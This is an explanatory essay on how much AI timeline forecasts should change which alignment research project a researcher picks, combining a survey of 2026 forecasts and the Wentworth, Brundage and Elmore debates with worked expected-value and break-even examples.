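# How much should an AI timeline estimate change which alignment research project a researcher chooses?

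## What does it mean for a research choice to depend on a timeline estimate?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Some improve the training methods and tests that AI companies apply to their current models. Others do foundational research on the basic concepts and theory of agents and alignment, and may wait a decade before anyone can use the results. A project's lead time is the time between starting it and having results that developers can use in the AI systems that matter.

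Many researchers think the systems that matter most will arrive with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a person's timeline is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates. In conversation, people usually reduce it to a single year and say that their timelines are "short" or "long".

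A theory that needs ten more years of work is no use if AGI arrives in three, so a researcher who expects that should presumably work on something else. But it is hard to say how much weight the timeline deserves, because other factors also affect the choice. One is alignment difficulty, or how much new understanding developers need before very capable AI reliably does what they intend. If existing techniques nearly suffice, refining them is a good use of time under almost any timeline. Another is personal fit, or how much more a given person achieves on one kind of work than on another. A third is takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. People often confuse takeoff speed with timelines, but two researchers can agree that AGI will arrive in 2030 and disagree about whether the next stage lasts three months or ten years. The one who expects ten years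 also expects plenty of time to study human-level systems before anything stronger exists.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Some of the shortest published forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group forecasts several easily confused milestones. An AI is an Automated Coder if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. It is the closest of the three to AGI as defined above, but it sets a higher bar, since AGI only has to match people.

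These forecasts changed considerably during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

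The main change in between was a document in which METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November was below 4%.

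Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. Outsiders therefore cannot check the central number. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The November update combines several methods, whose typical dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of them use data about the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasters also said they had reached no strong conclusion about why their earlier model had gone wrong.

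At the other end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May by its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at predicting events). The Institute set a demanding bar for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

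Other forecasts fall in the gap. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own distribution and an earlier one by Kokotajlo. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) explains that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.

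| Forecast | What has to exist | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Development as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
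| Hassabis, October 2026, in Tom's Guide | Human-level cognition | None given | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026, in Ord's essay for Forethought | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None given | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, 2026, in his essay for Forethought | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | None given | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
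| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AGI by the Institute's definition, as judged by a majority of the panel | That it happens before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | The same | Median 2047 |

The dates in the last column are not directly comparable. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differences in the milestones being forecast, and part comes from the conditions attached to the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecast excludes the possibility that companies or governments deliberately slow progress, while the Institute's dates exclude the one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including that chance lowers the panel's probability of AGI by 2039 from 25% to roughly 20%. The panel also answered half a year before METR's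 report came out.

Even so, a real disagreement remains, and the recent record does not settle it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. He had guessed that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI systems had reached 94% by September. That is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though most of what Todd scored was benchmarks and revenue. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), looked at how AI performs on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. He argued that the length of research task AI can reliably complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Both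 can be right, because AI may have beaten forecasts on tidy problems while falling short of them on messy ones, and how soon AGI arrives depends heavily on progress on the messy ones.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), took a middle position on the METR report. He thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and that some people were overreacting to evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

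The forecasts also change quickly compared with the length of a research project. On Metaculus, a website that pools many forecasters' predictions, the average forecast time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period, according to a chart reproduced in Ord's essay for Forethought. Five years is about the length of a doctorate, so the forecast could have changed that much between a student's first year and last. Hassabis's estimate fell from five to ten years in December 2025 to two or three in October 2026, although he has also admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to get governments and the public to pay attention. Inc. Russia reported in November that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

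### Planning on a wide distribution

Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that most people should respond to lasting expert disagreement about AI timelines with a broad probability distribution, rather than trying to work out who is right.

Ord gives two reasons not to settle on a narrow range of years. First, smart and well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range must think it very unlikely that the people outside it see things more clearly. But if two equally competent camps disagree, each should expect the other to be right about half the time. Second, the experts are less sure than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines, but the distribution Ord examined peaked in 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. It put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next one, 13% on the one after that and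 24% on everything later. "Four years" is a fair statement of his median, but it summarizes his view badly because it leaves out how widely the probability is spread.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, broke down the variation in expert forecasts across all its questions about AI. About half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A researcher who adopts a single expert's distribution therefore includes that expert's uncertainty but ignores the disagreement between experts.

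Ord's advice to plan for a broad range of timelines still applies, even though the November forecasts, which came out after he wrote, put far more probability on the next two years than he does. Mowshowitz, who takes 2027 very seriously, similarly concludes that a plan is bad if it presumes more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Even someone who gives a 50% chance to AGI before 2028 still gives a 50% chance to it arriving later or never.

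Ord's advice to hold a broad distribution leaves open how much probability to put on the next five years. Ord puts about a fifth there, while Kokotajlo's distribution, which Ord also calls broad, put more than half there. A researcher could follow Ord's advice with either number and end up on a different project.

Ord warns against two ways of misusing uncertainty about timelines. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty is gone, when there will be time only for a hasty response.

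### Value, rank and cost

"Do timelines matter for research?" combines three questions that people often conflate. Does the timeline change how valuable a project is? Does it change which project ranks first? How much does a researcher lose by getting the ranking wrong?

Ord's own case shows how the answers can differ. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, he came to think there was no time to write another. He now thinks he overrated that argument. A book takes about five years from planning to real influence, and he thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner. If the book is worthless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be with no deadline.

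The date lowers the book's value by a fifth. Whether it changes Ord's choice depends on what else he could do. Suppose his best alternative would deliver its value immediately. If that alternative is worth less than 80% of the book's original value, he should still write the book. If it is worth between 80% and 100%, the deadline makes the alternative the better choice, but ignoring the deadline and writing the book would lose him at most a fifth of the alternative's value. Under Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, the book keeps less than half of its original value, so many more alternatives are better than the book, and ignoring the deadline could lose him more than half of the alternative's value.

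Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time once they take timelines into account. He thinks this because people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose much of its value and still be the better choice. The guess isn't based on data, and it presumably reflects his own fairly long timeline. It also covers careers and projects of all kinds. Alignment researchers choosing between two similar research agendas may well face a smaller gap between best and second best, in which case a timeline estimate would change their choice more often.

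All of this fits into one formula. The expected value of project *i* is

$$V_i = \sum_t P(t)\, L(t)\, v_i(t)$$

where the sum runs over possible arrival dates *t*. *P*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at *t*, which is to say the researcher's timeline. *v<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the amount of usable research progress that project *i* has produced if AGI arrives at that date, so a project with a ten-year lead time scores close to zero for every date in the next decade. *L*(*t*) is leverage: how much a fixed amount of good work changes the outcome, given that AGI arrives at *t*. Leverage may well differ between early and late dates, but setting it to 1 throughout makes it easier to see what the probabilities do by themselves.

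Project *A* has a higher expected value than project *B* when the sum of *P*(*t*)*L*(*t*)[*v<sub>A</sub>*(*t*) − *v<sub>B</sub>*(*t*)] over all dates *t* is positive. If *A* yields more than *B* at every date, the sum is positive whatever the probabilities are, so changing the timeline estimate can't put *B* ahead. The timeline affects the ranking only when one project is better if AGI comes early and the other is better if it comes late. Even then, the probabilities have to change enough to turn the sum from positive to negative. If news about AI progress cuts a project's expected value by a third, the researcher still doesn't know whether to drop it, because the other project may have lost as much or more.

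Using the formula also requires choosing which event *t* refers to. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a particular capability, its impact in the physical world, the moment when humans are in effect no longer part of AI research, and the point of no return, after which human decisions cannot change how things turn out. These could fall years apart. For choosing research, the useful date is the one after which new results stop helping. Ord picked his threshold for roughly this reason, because people will mostly want their plans to pay off before it. If a researcher's work would stay useful until something closer to Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives, but they use a forecast for an Automated Coder, they will plan for too early a date.

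### A worked example

Suppose a researcher is choosing between project A, which improves an existing alignment technique, and project B, which is foundational. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume there are only two possible worlds, a short-timeline world in which AGI arrives within five years and a long-timeline world in which it arrives later. All the values below are invented for illustration.

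| | Short-timeline world | Long-timeline world |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 4 | 5 |
| Project B | 1 | 8 |

Project A is useful soon and gains only a little from extra time. Project B is nearly useless if AGI comes early and worth a good deal more than A if it comes late. Let *p* be the probability of the short-timeline world. Then

$$V_A = 4p + 5(1-p) = 5 - p$$

$$V_B = 1p + 8(1-p) = 8 - 7p$$

The two are equal when 5 − *p* = 8 − 7*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. Below this break-even probability the researcher should choose B, and above it A. The break-even probability depends only on the gap between the projects in each world. Here it is 0.5 because A is ahead by 3 in the short-timeline world and B is ahead by 3 in the long one. If B were ahead by 9 in the long-timeline world, it would be 9/(9 + 3), or 0.75.

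| *p* | Value of A | Value of B | Better project | Cost of choosing the other | Gain from knowing the truth first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 7.3 | B | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | B | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Tie | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 | A | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.7 | A | 2.4 | 0.3 |

If a researcher reads alarming news and raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.4, the value of Project B drops 29%, from 7.3 to 5.2. This large drop doesn't change the decision, because B is still the better project.

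Now suppose the same researcher moves from 0.4 to 0.6. This step is smaller, but it crosses break-even, so the best project changes from B to A. At *p* = 0.6, B is worth 3.8 and A is worth 4.4, so staying with B loses 0.6, or about 14% of the best available value. Losses are generally small near break-even because the two projects are almost equally good there. They are larger farther from break-even. A researcher who stays with B when the right probability is 0.9 loses 2.4 out of 4.1, well over half.

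Regret is the value lost by choosing a project that turns out not to be the best one. The 0.6 is the expected regret, averaged over both worlds. If the chosen project turns out to be the wrong one, the actual regret is 3, even though the researcher may have reasoned perfectly well. A researcher who picked B gets 1 instead of 4 if AGI arrives in year three, and one who picked A gets 5 instead of 8 if timelines are long.

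Better information could prevent that larger loss. The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing. At *p* = 0.5, either project has an expected value of 4.5. A researcher who could first learn for certain which world they were in would choose A in the short-timeline world and get 4, or B in the long one and get 8, for an average of 6. The gain of 1.5 is a third of the original expected value. It is largest at *p* = 0.5, where choosing one project over the other makes no difference to expected value.

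A realistic piece of research on timelines would leave the researcher uncertain about AGI. It might move their estimate from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal chances. They would then choose B and expect 5.2, or choose A and expect 4.4, for an average of 4.8. The gain is 0.3, compared with 1.5 from certainty. For a researcher who starts at 0.2, evidence that can only move the estimate to 0.1 or 0.3 has no value for this decision, because they will choose B either way. Waiting for better evidence is not a dependable alternative. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project, asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecast for an Automated Coder, answered that the uncertainty should shrink on average but could easily grow. Growth would be most likely if AGI came to look further off, because the probability would then spread over more years.

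Ord gives a one-in-five chance within five years, so *p* = 0.2 and B scores 6.6 to A's 4.8. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel must have a lower *p*, since they reach roughly 20% only by 2039. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, with its median in 2030, puts *p* a little above 0.5, which slightly favours A. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts give 35% to 65% for the period before 2028 alone, so over five years they favour A more strongly. With these invented values, then, forecasters disagree enough to change which project is better. But a researcher who takes Ord's advice and combines the different forecasts will get a *p* closer to the middle. For example, giving equal weight to a forecaster at 0.2 and another at 0.8 puts *p* at 0.5, where the choice hardly matters.

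The conditions attached to a forecast can affect the choice of project as much as the forecast itself. Suppose the researcher accepts a 60% chance of AGI within five years if nobody deliberately slows development, but also thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would push AGI past the five-year mark. The probability they should use is then 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which makes B the better project after all, even though their view of the technology hasn't changed.

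Personal fit can outweigh a change in the timeline estimate. Suppose the researcher is twice as productive on foundational work, so that B yields 2 in the short-timeline world and 16 in the long one. B's expected value becomes 16 − 14*p*, while A's stays at 5 − *p*, and the break-even value of *p* rises from 0.5 to about 0.85. Moving *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 flipped the choice before, but now B leads at both values, by 10.4 to 4.6 at 0.4 and by 7.6 to 4.4 at 0.6.

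This version of the example also shows how much a researcher can lose through the habit Ord warns about, reducing a distribution to a single date. At *p* = 0.6, the short-timeline world is more likely. A researcher who plans only for that world will compare A's 4 with B's 2 and choose A, even though A's expected value is 3.2 lower than B's 7.6.

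## Do timelines matter only when they are very short?

The worked example had a single cut-off at five years, so the only part of a researcher's timeline that affected the choice was the probability on each side of it. John Wentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, argued that real decisions are mostly like this, and that the cut-offs come early. If he is right, alignment researchers can ignore much of the disagreement between forecasters, because it concerns dates too far off to affect what they should do now.

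### The argument from implementation time

Wentworth, who works on foundational questions himself, argues in four steps:

1. At any given time, a competent team could implement the best available alignment idea, run some basic tests and deploy it within about 18 months.
2. As long as AGI takeoff is more than about 18 months away, then, nobody has to settle for today's best idea. Researchers should improve their basic understanding, run whatever experiments help most with that, and look for better ideas.
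3. Recruitment and training have a longer threshold, about five years, because a brilliant newcomer may need three to five years of study before making important progress. If AGI is further off than that, the field should invest heavily in newcomers and in mentoring them.
4. Few decisions have a threshold beyond five years. Whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away may greatly affect humanity's chances of survival, but it rarely affects what a researcher should do next.

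Wentworth allows that experiments and engineering may be the best way to gain basic understanding, so the second step is not a recommendation to do theory. "Long-term" research in his sense could include much work on current models.

He also doesn't claim that timelines never matter. In the comments under his post, he explained that they matter when there is a nontrivial probability of takeoff within roughly 18 months, and he noted that most people making forecasts in 2022 were very confident it wouldn't come that soon. His claim is about which part of the probability distribution a researcher needs to know. Suppose project A is ahead of project B by *a* if AGI arrives before some threshold *τ*, and B is ahead by *b* if it arrives at any later date. With leverage set to 1, the formula from the first section reduces to

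$$V_A - V_B = a\,F(\tau) - b\,(1 - F(\tau))$$

where *F*(*τ*) is the probability that AGI arrives before the threshold. Nothing else about the timeline appears in it. Two researchers who agree on *F*(*τ*) should make the same choice, even if one of them otherwise expects AGI in the 2030s and the other expects it in the 2090s. The worked example has exactly this form, with a threshold of five years and with *a* and *b* both equal to 3.

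### Research that needs more time than that

The second step overlooks how long researchers can look for new ideas before they must start implementing one, which still depends on the timeline. If implementation takes a year and a half and AGI is *T* years away, researchers have *T* − 1.5 years to find something better than today's best idea. That is 18 months if AGI is three years away and eight and a half years if it is ten years away. A project that delivers nothing for its first five years is worthless in the first case but reasonable in the second, even though both timelines are beyond Wentworth's threshold.

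A commenter called sudo made much the same objection. Some ideas, such as a rigorous definition of agency, could help enormously but probably won't help at all without years of work. Others, such as better ways of confining a dangerous AI, may gain only a few weeks but are available soon. The commenter made a comparison with self-driving cars, where a company that wants an impressive demonstration right away will rely on detailed maps, special road markings and many hand-written rules, while one that wants a car that can drive anywhere will probably work on training better general models.

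Wentworth replied that this was where they really disagreed. He thinks the foundational progress that matters comes mostly from solving "convergent subproblems", obstacles that many approaches to alignment have in common. Solving one helps several approaches, so some of the benefit should arrive early. He gave his own work on abstraction as an example. He began it while thinking about the theory of agents, but it may also help people build tools for interpreting existing models. He doubts that research on defining agency is on the right path if it doesn't address a shared obstacle.

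In terms of the worked example, Wentworth's view implies that B's value of 1 in the short-timeline world is too low for good foundational research. If the right value is 3, B's expected value becomes 8 − 5*p* and the break-even probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If it is 4 or more, B is at least as good as A in both worlds and the timeline does not affect the choice. His conclusion therefore depends more on this belief about how foundational research pays off than on the 18 months. He supports the belief with one example, his own research programme, which he describes only as potentially relevant to nearer-term work. A researcher considering a particular foundational project can at least ask what anyone could use from it if the work stopped after two years.

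Another commenter, jacob_cannell, thought that theory stops being useful much earlier than Wentworth supposes. He pointed out that the basic principles of aerodynamics were worked out decades before the Wright brothers tested their designs. If AGI is less than ten years away, he argued, the important early theory is probably already done, and it is unwise to start a research career that will produce nothing for five years. If AGI is less than five years away, he suggested becoming a research engineer or getting to know the people who will build it. One historical analogy can't establish those numbers, and this one concerns theory that helps people build a technology. Theory that helps make the technology safe could still be missing when the builders are nearly done. But if he is roughly right, ten years is also a threshold for choosing research.

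In *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research*, Nathan Helm-Burger (2022) accepted both of Wentworth's thresholds but rejected his conclusion. He argued that the field might have as little as five years, and that this possibility lowers the expected value of mentoring and of research that requires many hours of sequential work.

That is true, but a project that loses value doesn't necessarily drop in rank. Helm-Burger expected AGI in about ten years, give or take five. He also gave a roughly 5% chance that an AI would start rapidly improving itself within five years without a large new investment in computing power, and perhaps a 10% chance in the five years after that. Those numbers put the probability of a short timeline well below the worked example's break-even point of 0.5, so the foundational project would still be the better choice. He most wanted to see a secure environment for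 testing dangerous models, and he thought the field would need one eventually, so building it too early would waste nothing. Anyone who agrees can support the project without sharing his timeline.

### Broad aims and particular projects

Miles Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, reached a similar conclusion from his experience in AI policy. He worked at OpenAI at the time but was giving his own views. He agreed that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away, but he thought most of the right actions are the same within a more reasonable range. In his view, people should improve how companies assess the risks of their systems, help AI developers coordinate, get serious regulation started, bring competent and well-intentioned people into companies and governments, and do basic safety and policy research.

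He argued in part that accurate forecasts had helped him less than one might expect. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this didn't prepare them all that well. Someone still had to examine each new system, coordinate with other organizations and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts. After about a decade in the field, he could think of few cases where, beyond showing that AGI was worth taking seriously, more confidence about timelines would have helped much. He admitted this was perhaps the least compelling of his reasons, since it amounts to an absence of evidence.

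Brundage said he would change his mind if he saw several historical cases where people sensibly changed their plans because of research on timelines, and where the general plausibility of AGI this century would not have justified the change. Realistic examples of timeline differences, within a reasonable range, that led to substantially different policy conclusions would also change his mind. He would also reconsider if work on timelines turned out to be a very good stepping stone to other work he valued.

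Possible examples of the second item are easy to find. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that supporting candidates for junior political offices is more valuable if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because they have time to reach more powerful offices. Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready now look most valuable if AGI arrives soon. Carl Shulman argued in the comments on Brundage's post that if an expensive measure pays off only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that justifies spending twice as much. Brundage wasn't convinced that such spending was as sensitive to timelines as it first appears, but said that if he rewrote the post he would probably mention it as a prominent counterexample, along with some of the commenters' points about alignment agendas.

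The larger problem for someone choosing a research project is that Brundage's list consists of broad aims. "Basic safety research" may well be worth doing under any timeline, but both projects in the worked example fit that description, so it doesn't help a researcher choose between them. Another commenter distinguished broad aims from specific questions and said that, about once a week, a conversation about careers or community-building raised a specific question whose answer turned out to depend on AI timelines.

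A technical safety researcher commenting on the same post said their choice of research problem would depend on the timeline. With five years left, they would probably scale up the most promising existing approaches, "warts and all". With ten, they would prioritize conceptual progress that others could scale up later. With twenty, they would build the field by clarifying what the problems are, mentoring people and improving how the community reasons. The researcher agreed with much of what Brundage wrote, but would find better timelines quite useful for choosing problems and guessed, without survey data, that 25–50% of AI safety researchers would too. Even if that guess is right, at least half of safety researchers would not find better timelines so useful for this purpose.

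The same researcher suggested that the logarithm of the deadline matters more than the deadline itself, so the difference between 5 and 10 years is very relevant to decisions and the difference between 20 and 25 is much less so. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios count equally, so going from 20 years to 25 counts about a third as much as doubling from 5 to 10. But the rule also implies that going from 10 years to 30 should matter more than going from 5 to 10, because it triples the deadline, and Wentworth thinks it hardly matters at all. The rule even makes the difference between 30 years and 100 more important than the difference between 5 and 10, which is hard to believe, and the researcher's examples stop at 25. The rule is probably fairly accurate from about 5 to 20 years and inaccurate beyond that.

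Splitting the long-timeline world in two shows what is at stake in that range. Suppose project B yields 4 if AGI arrives between five and ten years from now and 10 if it arrives later, while A yields 5 in both cases. (B's original value of 8 is the average of 4 and 10 when the later period is twice as likely.) Two researchers each give a 20% chance to the first five years, so that A is worth 4.8 to both of them. They disagree about the rest:

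| | Years 0–5 | Years 5–10 | After year 10 | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 20% | 60% | 20% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Second researcher | 20% | 20% | 60% | 4.8 | 7.0 |

The first should choose A and the second should choose B, even though they agree about the next five years. So a later threshold is possible. But A is the better choice for the first researcher only because their forecast is oddly concentrated, with a 20% chance of AGI within five years and an 80% chance within ten, and even then A is better by only 0.2. Someone who follows Ord's advice and spreads their probability widely is unlikely to have a forecast like this.

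Some researchers nonetheless treat ten years as the cutoff that matters for the field as a whole. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a discussion between two of them, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen explains why he wants to argue that AGI isn't extremely likely within ten years. He thinks people working to reduce existential risk put too much of their effort into plans that help only if AGI is extremely likely by then.

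Brundage later changed his mind about the value of forecasting. In 2024, he wrote that most policymakers won't act unless they think a situation is urgent, so if AGI is close, someone has to credibly explain why. That is a reason to produce forecasts to persuade people, and it doesn't conflict with his earlier claim that most of the right actions stay the same.

### Is 18 months long enough?

When a commenter asked Wentworth where the 18 months came from, he said relatively complicated software projects generally take that long. He argued that a project takes longer only if the engineers have run into unsolved research problems or the organization is badly run, and he was assuming a competent team. He regards 18 months as an upper bound. His own guess is under six months, and he added the rest because people tend to underestimate how long their plans will take.

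This is plausible as a rule about software, but in alignment, unsolved research problems are normal. If the best current idea works on small models and nobody knows whether it will work on much more capable ones, implementing it includes finding out. Wentworth could classify that work as research, but it would still have to happen before AGI arrives. "Some basic tests" may also be too few for a system that its supervisors can't fully evaluate.

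Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, shows how much an estimate of the time to deployment depends on its starting point. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version in 2017 that worked on simulated robots and Atari games. About four and a half years later, in January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained with the method the default in its commercial interface. Wentworth could fairly reply that much of that time went on research, and that language models worth training this way barely existed in 2017. Eighteen months may be right for the final stage of deploying a method that already works, but too short for the whole path from a promising idea to a widely used one.

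Adoption also takes time after the engineering is finished. Helm-Burger warned that building a secure testing environment wouldn't be enough, because persuading AI developers to use it consistently could take a while. A commenter on Brundage's post estimated that people would need at least three to five years to recognize and scale up even a sudden insight into how to build AGI. Companies have strong commercial reasons to pursue such an insight. It's not obvious why they would adopt a safety technique faster, particularly if it makes their models slower or more expensive.

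On the other hand, AI may do more and more of the implementation. Wentworth agreed that if this cuts the time needed, the period in which timelines matter becomes even shorter.

He also said that if implementation really took five years, he would care about the probability of takeoff on that timescale. He would then probably care a little about the difference between 10 years and 100, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100. A longer implementation time therefore raises his threshold but leaves the rest of his argument the same. The practical effect depends on how much probability people put on takeoff between 18 months and five years away, and many current forecasters put a lot there.

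### Plans that don't depend on the date

The dispute resumed in April 2025, after forecasts had shortened. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore (2025) argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was too high and too close, and should get on with reducing it. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. She granted that a good timeline estimate can be worth making, but thought an intervention that depends on every small change in the forecasts is too fragile to be worth working on.

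Elmore's best point is that some people who do respond to forecasts wrongly assume a project counts for nothing unless they finish it before their median date for AGI. A project may do some good every year before its peak, and AGI may well arrive after the median. She had seen people give up projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which was usually worse. In one of her examples, some people at PauseAI think that organizing protests takes too long and that everyone should try to go viral on social media instead. Elmore believes the protests have an impact all along and even help attract attention online.

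In the worked example, at *p* = 0.6, switching from B to A gains only about 14% of A's value. If that value builds up steadily over five years of work, a researcher who spends eight months finding A and getting up to speed loses about as much as the switch gains. Small changes in a forecast are therefore rarely worth acting on in the middle of a project.

Elmore's advice to choose a "timeline-robust" intervention is less convincing as a general rule. In the worked example, project A is the robust one because it yields 4 or 5, while B yields 1 or 8. But at *p* = 0.1, a researcher who always chose A would get 2.4 less than the 7.3 expected from B. Choosing the robust project loses little or nothing only when it is the best one or close to it. Elmore believes a pause meets this condition, but its robustness will not persuade people who disagree with her about that.

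The forum user tlevin replied to Elmore that people do plan too much around a median year, but that narrower forecasts would still be incredibly useful. By "timelines", tlevin meant the distribution of dates for the most important decisions about building transformative AI. If those decisions fall within the current US administration, campaigners, including PauseAI, need a different political strategy. If they come soon, the people making them may still remember what others said in 2025, which affects how useful public communication is compared with research. Philanthropists would also have less reason to save their money for later, and people would lose more by being away at graduate school.

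Some of these thresholds, such as the end of the current presidential term in January 2029, are unrelated to how long a project takes. But most of tlevin's examples concern politics, money or careers. Only one, whether the most transformative models will resemble today's, bears directly on the choice between technical projects. Wentworth thinks researchers should study that question directly instead of inferring the answer from a date.

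Other replies suggested how much forecasts must change to warrant a response. David Manheim thought the difference between five and seven years matters politically but doesn't change which policies a government needs. Benjamin Todd agreed that nobody should adjust their plans from month to month, but thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reassess their plans.

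### The thresholds and current forecasts

In 2022, Wentworth could treat his thresholds as remote because few forecasters expected AGI before them. The forecasts in the first section now compare quite differently with the same thresholds, counted from November 2026.

| Forecast | Within 18 months (spring 2028) | Within five years (late 2031) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026, if nobody deliberately slows development much | At least 35–65%, depending on the author | Higher |
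| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | Under 28% | A little over 50% |
| Ord, 2026 | Under 10% | About 20% |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Very likely small | Under 20% |

The milestones still differ from row to row, but anyone who accepts the first row has to take timelines seriously even by Wentworth's stricter threshold. If the short-timeline world in the worked example meant AGI within 18 months, forecasters within a single group would fall on both sides of the break-even probability of 0.5, so some would choose A and others B.

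Under Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, moving the threshold from 18 months to five years makes A the better project instead of B, because so much of the probability lies in between. Demis Hassabis's dates of 2028 or 2029 also fall mostly after the first threshold and well before the second.

Someone who agrees with the panel's median expert, and puts little probability on early dates, can mostly follow Wentworth's advice and ignore the rest of their timeline. The second condition matters because people who share a median near 2050 can still give quite different chances of AGI in the next five years. What counts as a "substantial" probability depends on the projects. If the break-even probability is 0.5, Ord's 20% is far too low to favour A. But if B were ahead by only 0.5 in the long-timeline world, the break-even probability would be about 0.14, and 20% would be enough.

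One commenter on Brundage's post cared whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was 1% or more than 10%, but cared much less whether it was one third or two thirds. Someone else asked about the difference between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2027. In 2022 that comparison was extreme, and Brundage might have put it outside his reasonable range. Today it is close to the gap between the forecasts of the panel's median expert and the AI Futures Project.

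Researchers can also reach a threshold as time passes, even if their forecasts don't change. In 2022, Helm-Burger's central estimate was that AGI was ten years away, arriving in 2032. That was twice Wentworth's five-year threshold for recruitment and training. For anyone who still holds that estimate, AGI is now less than six years away.

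## What do quantitative models say a better timeline estimate is worth?

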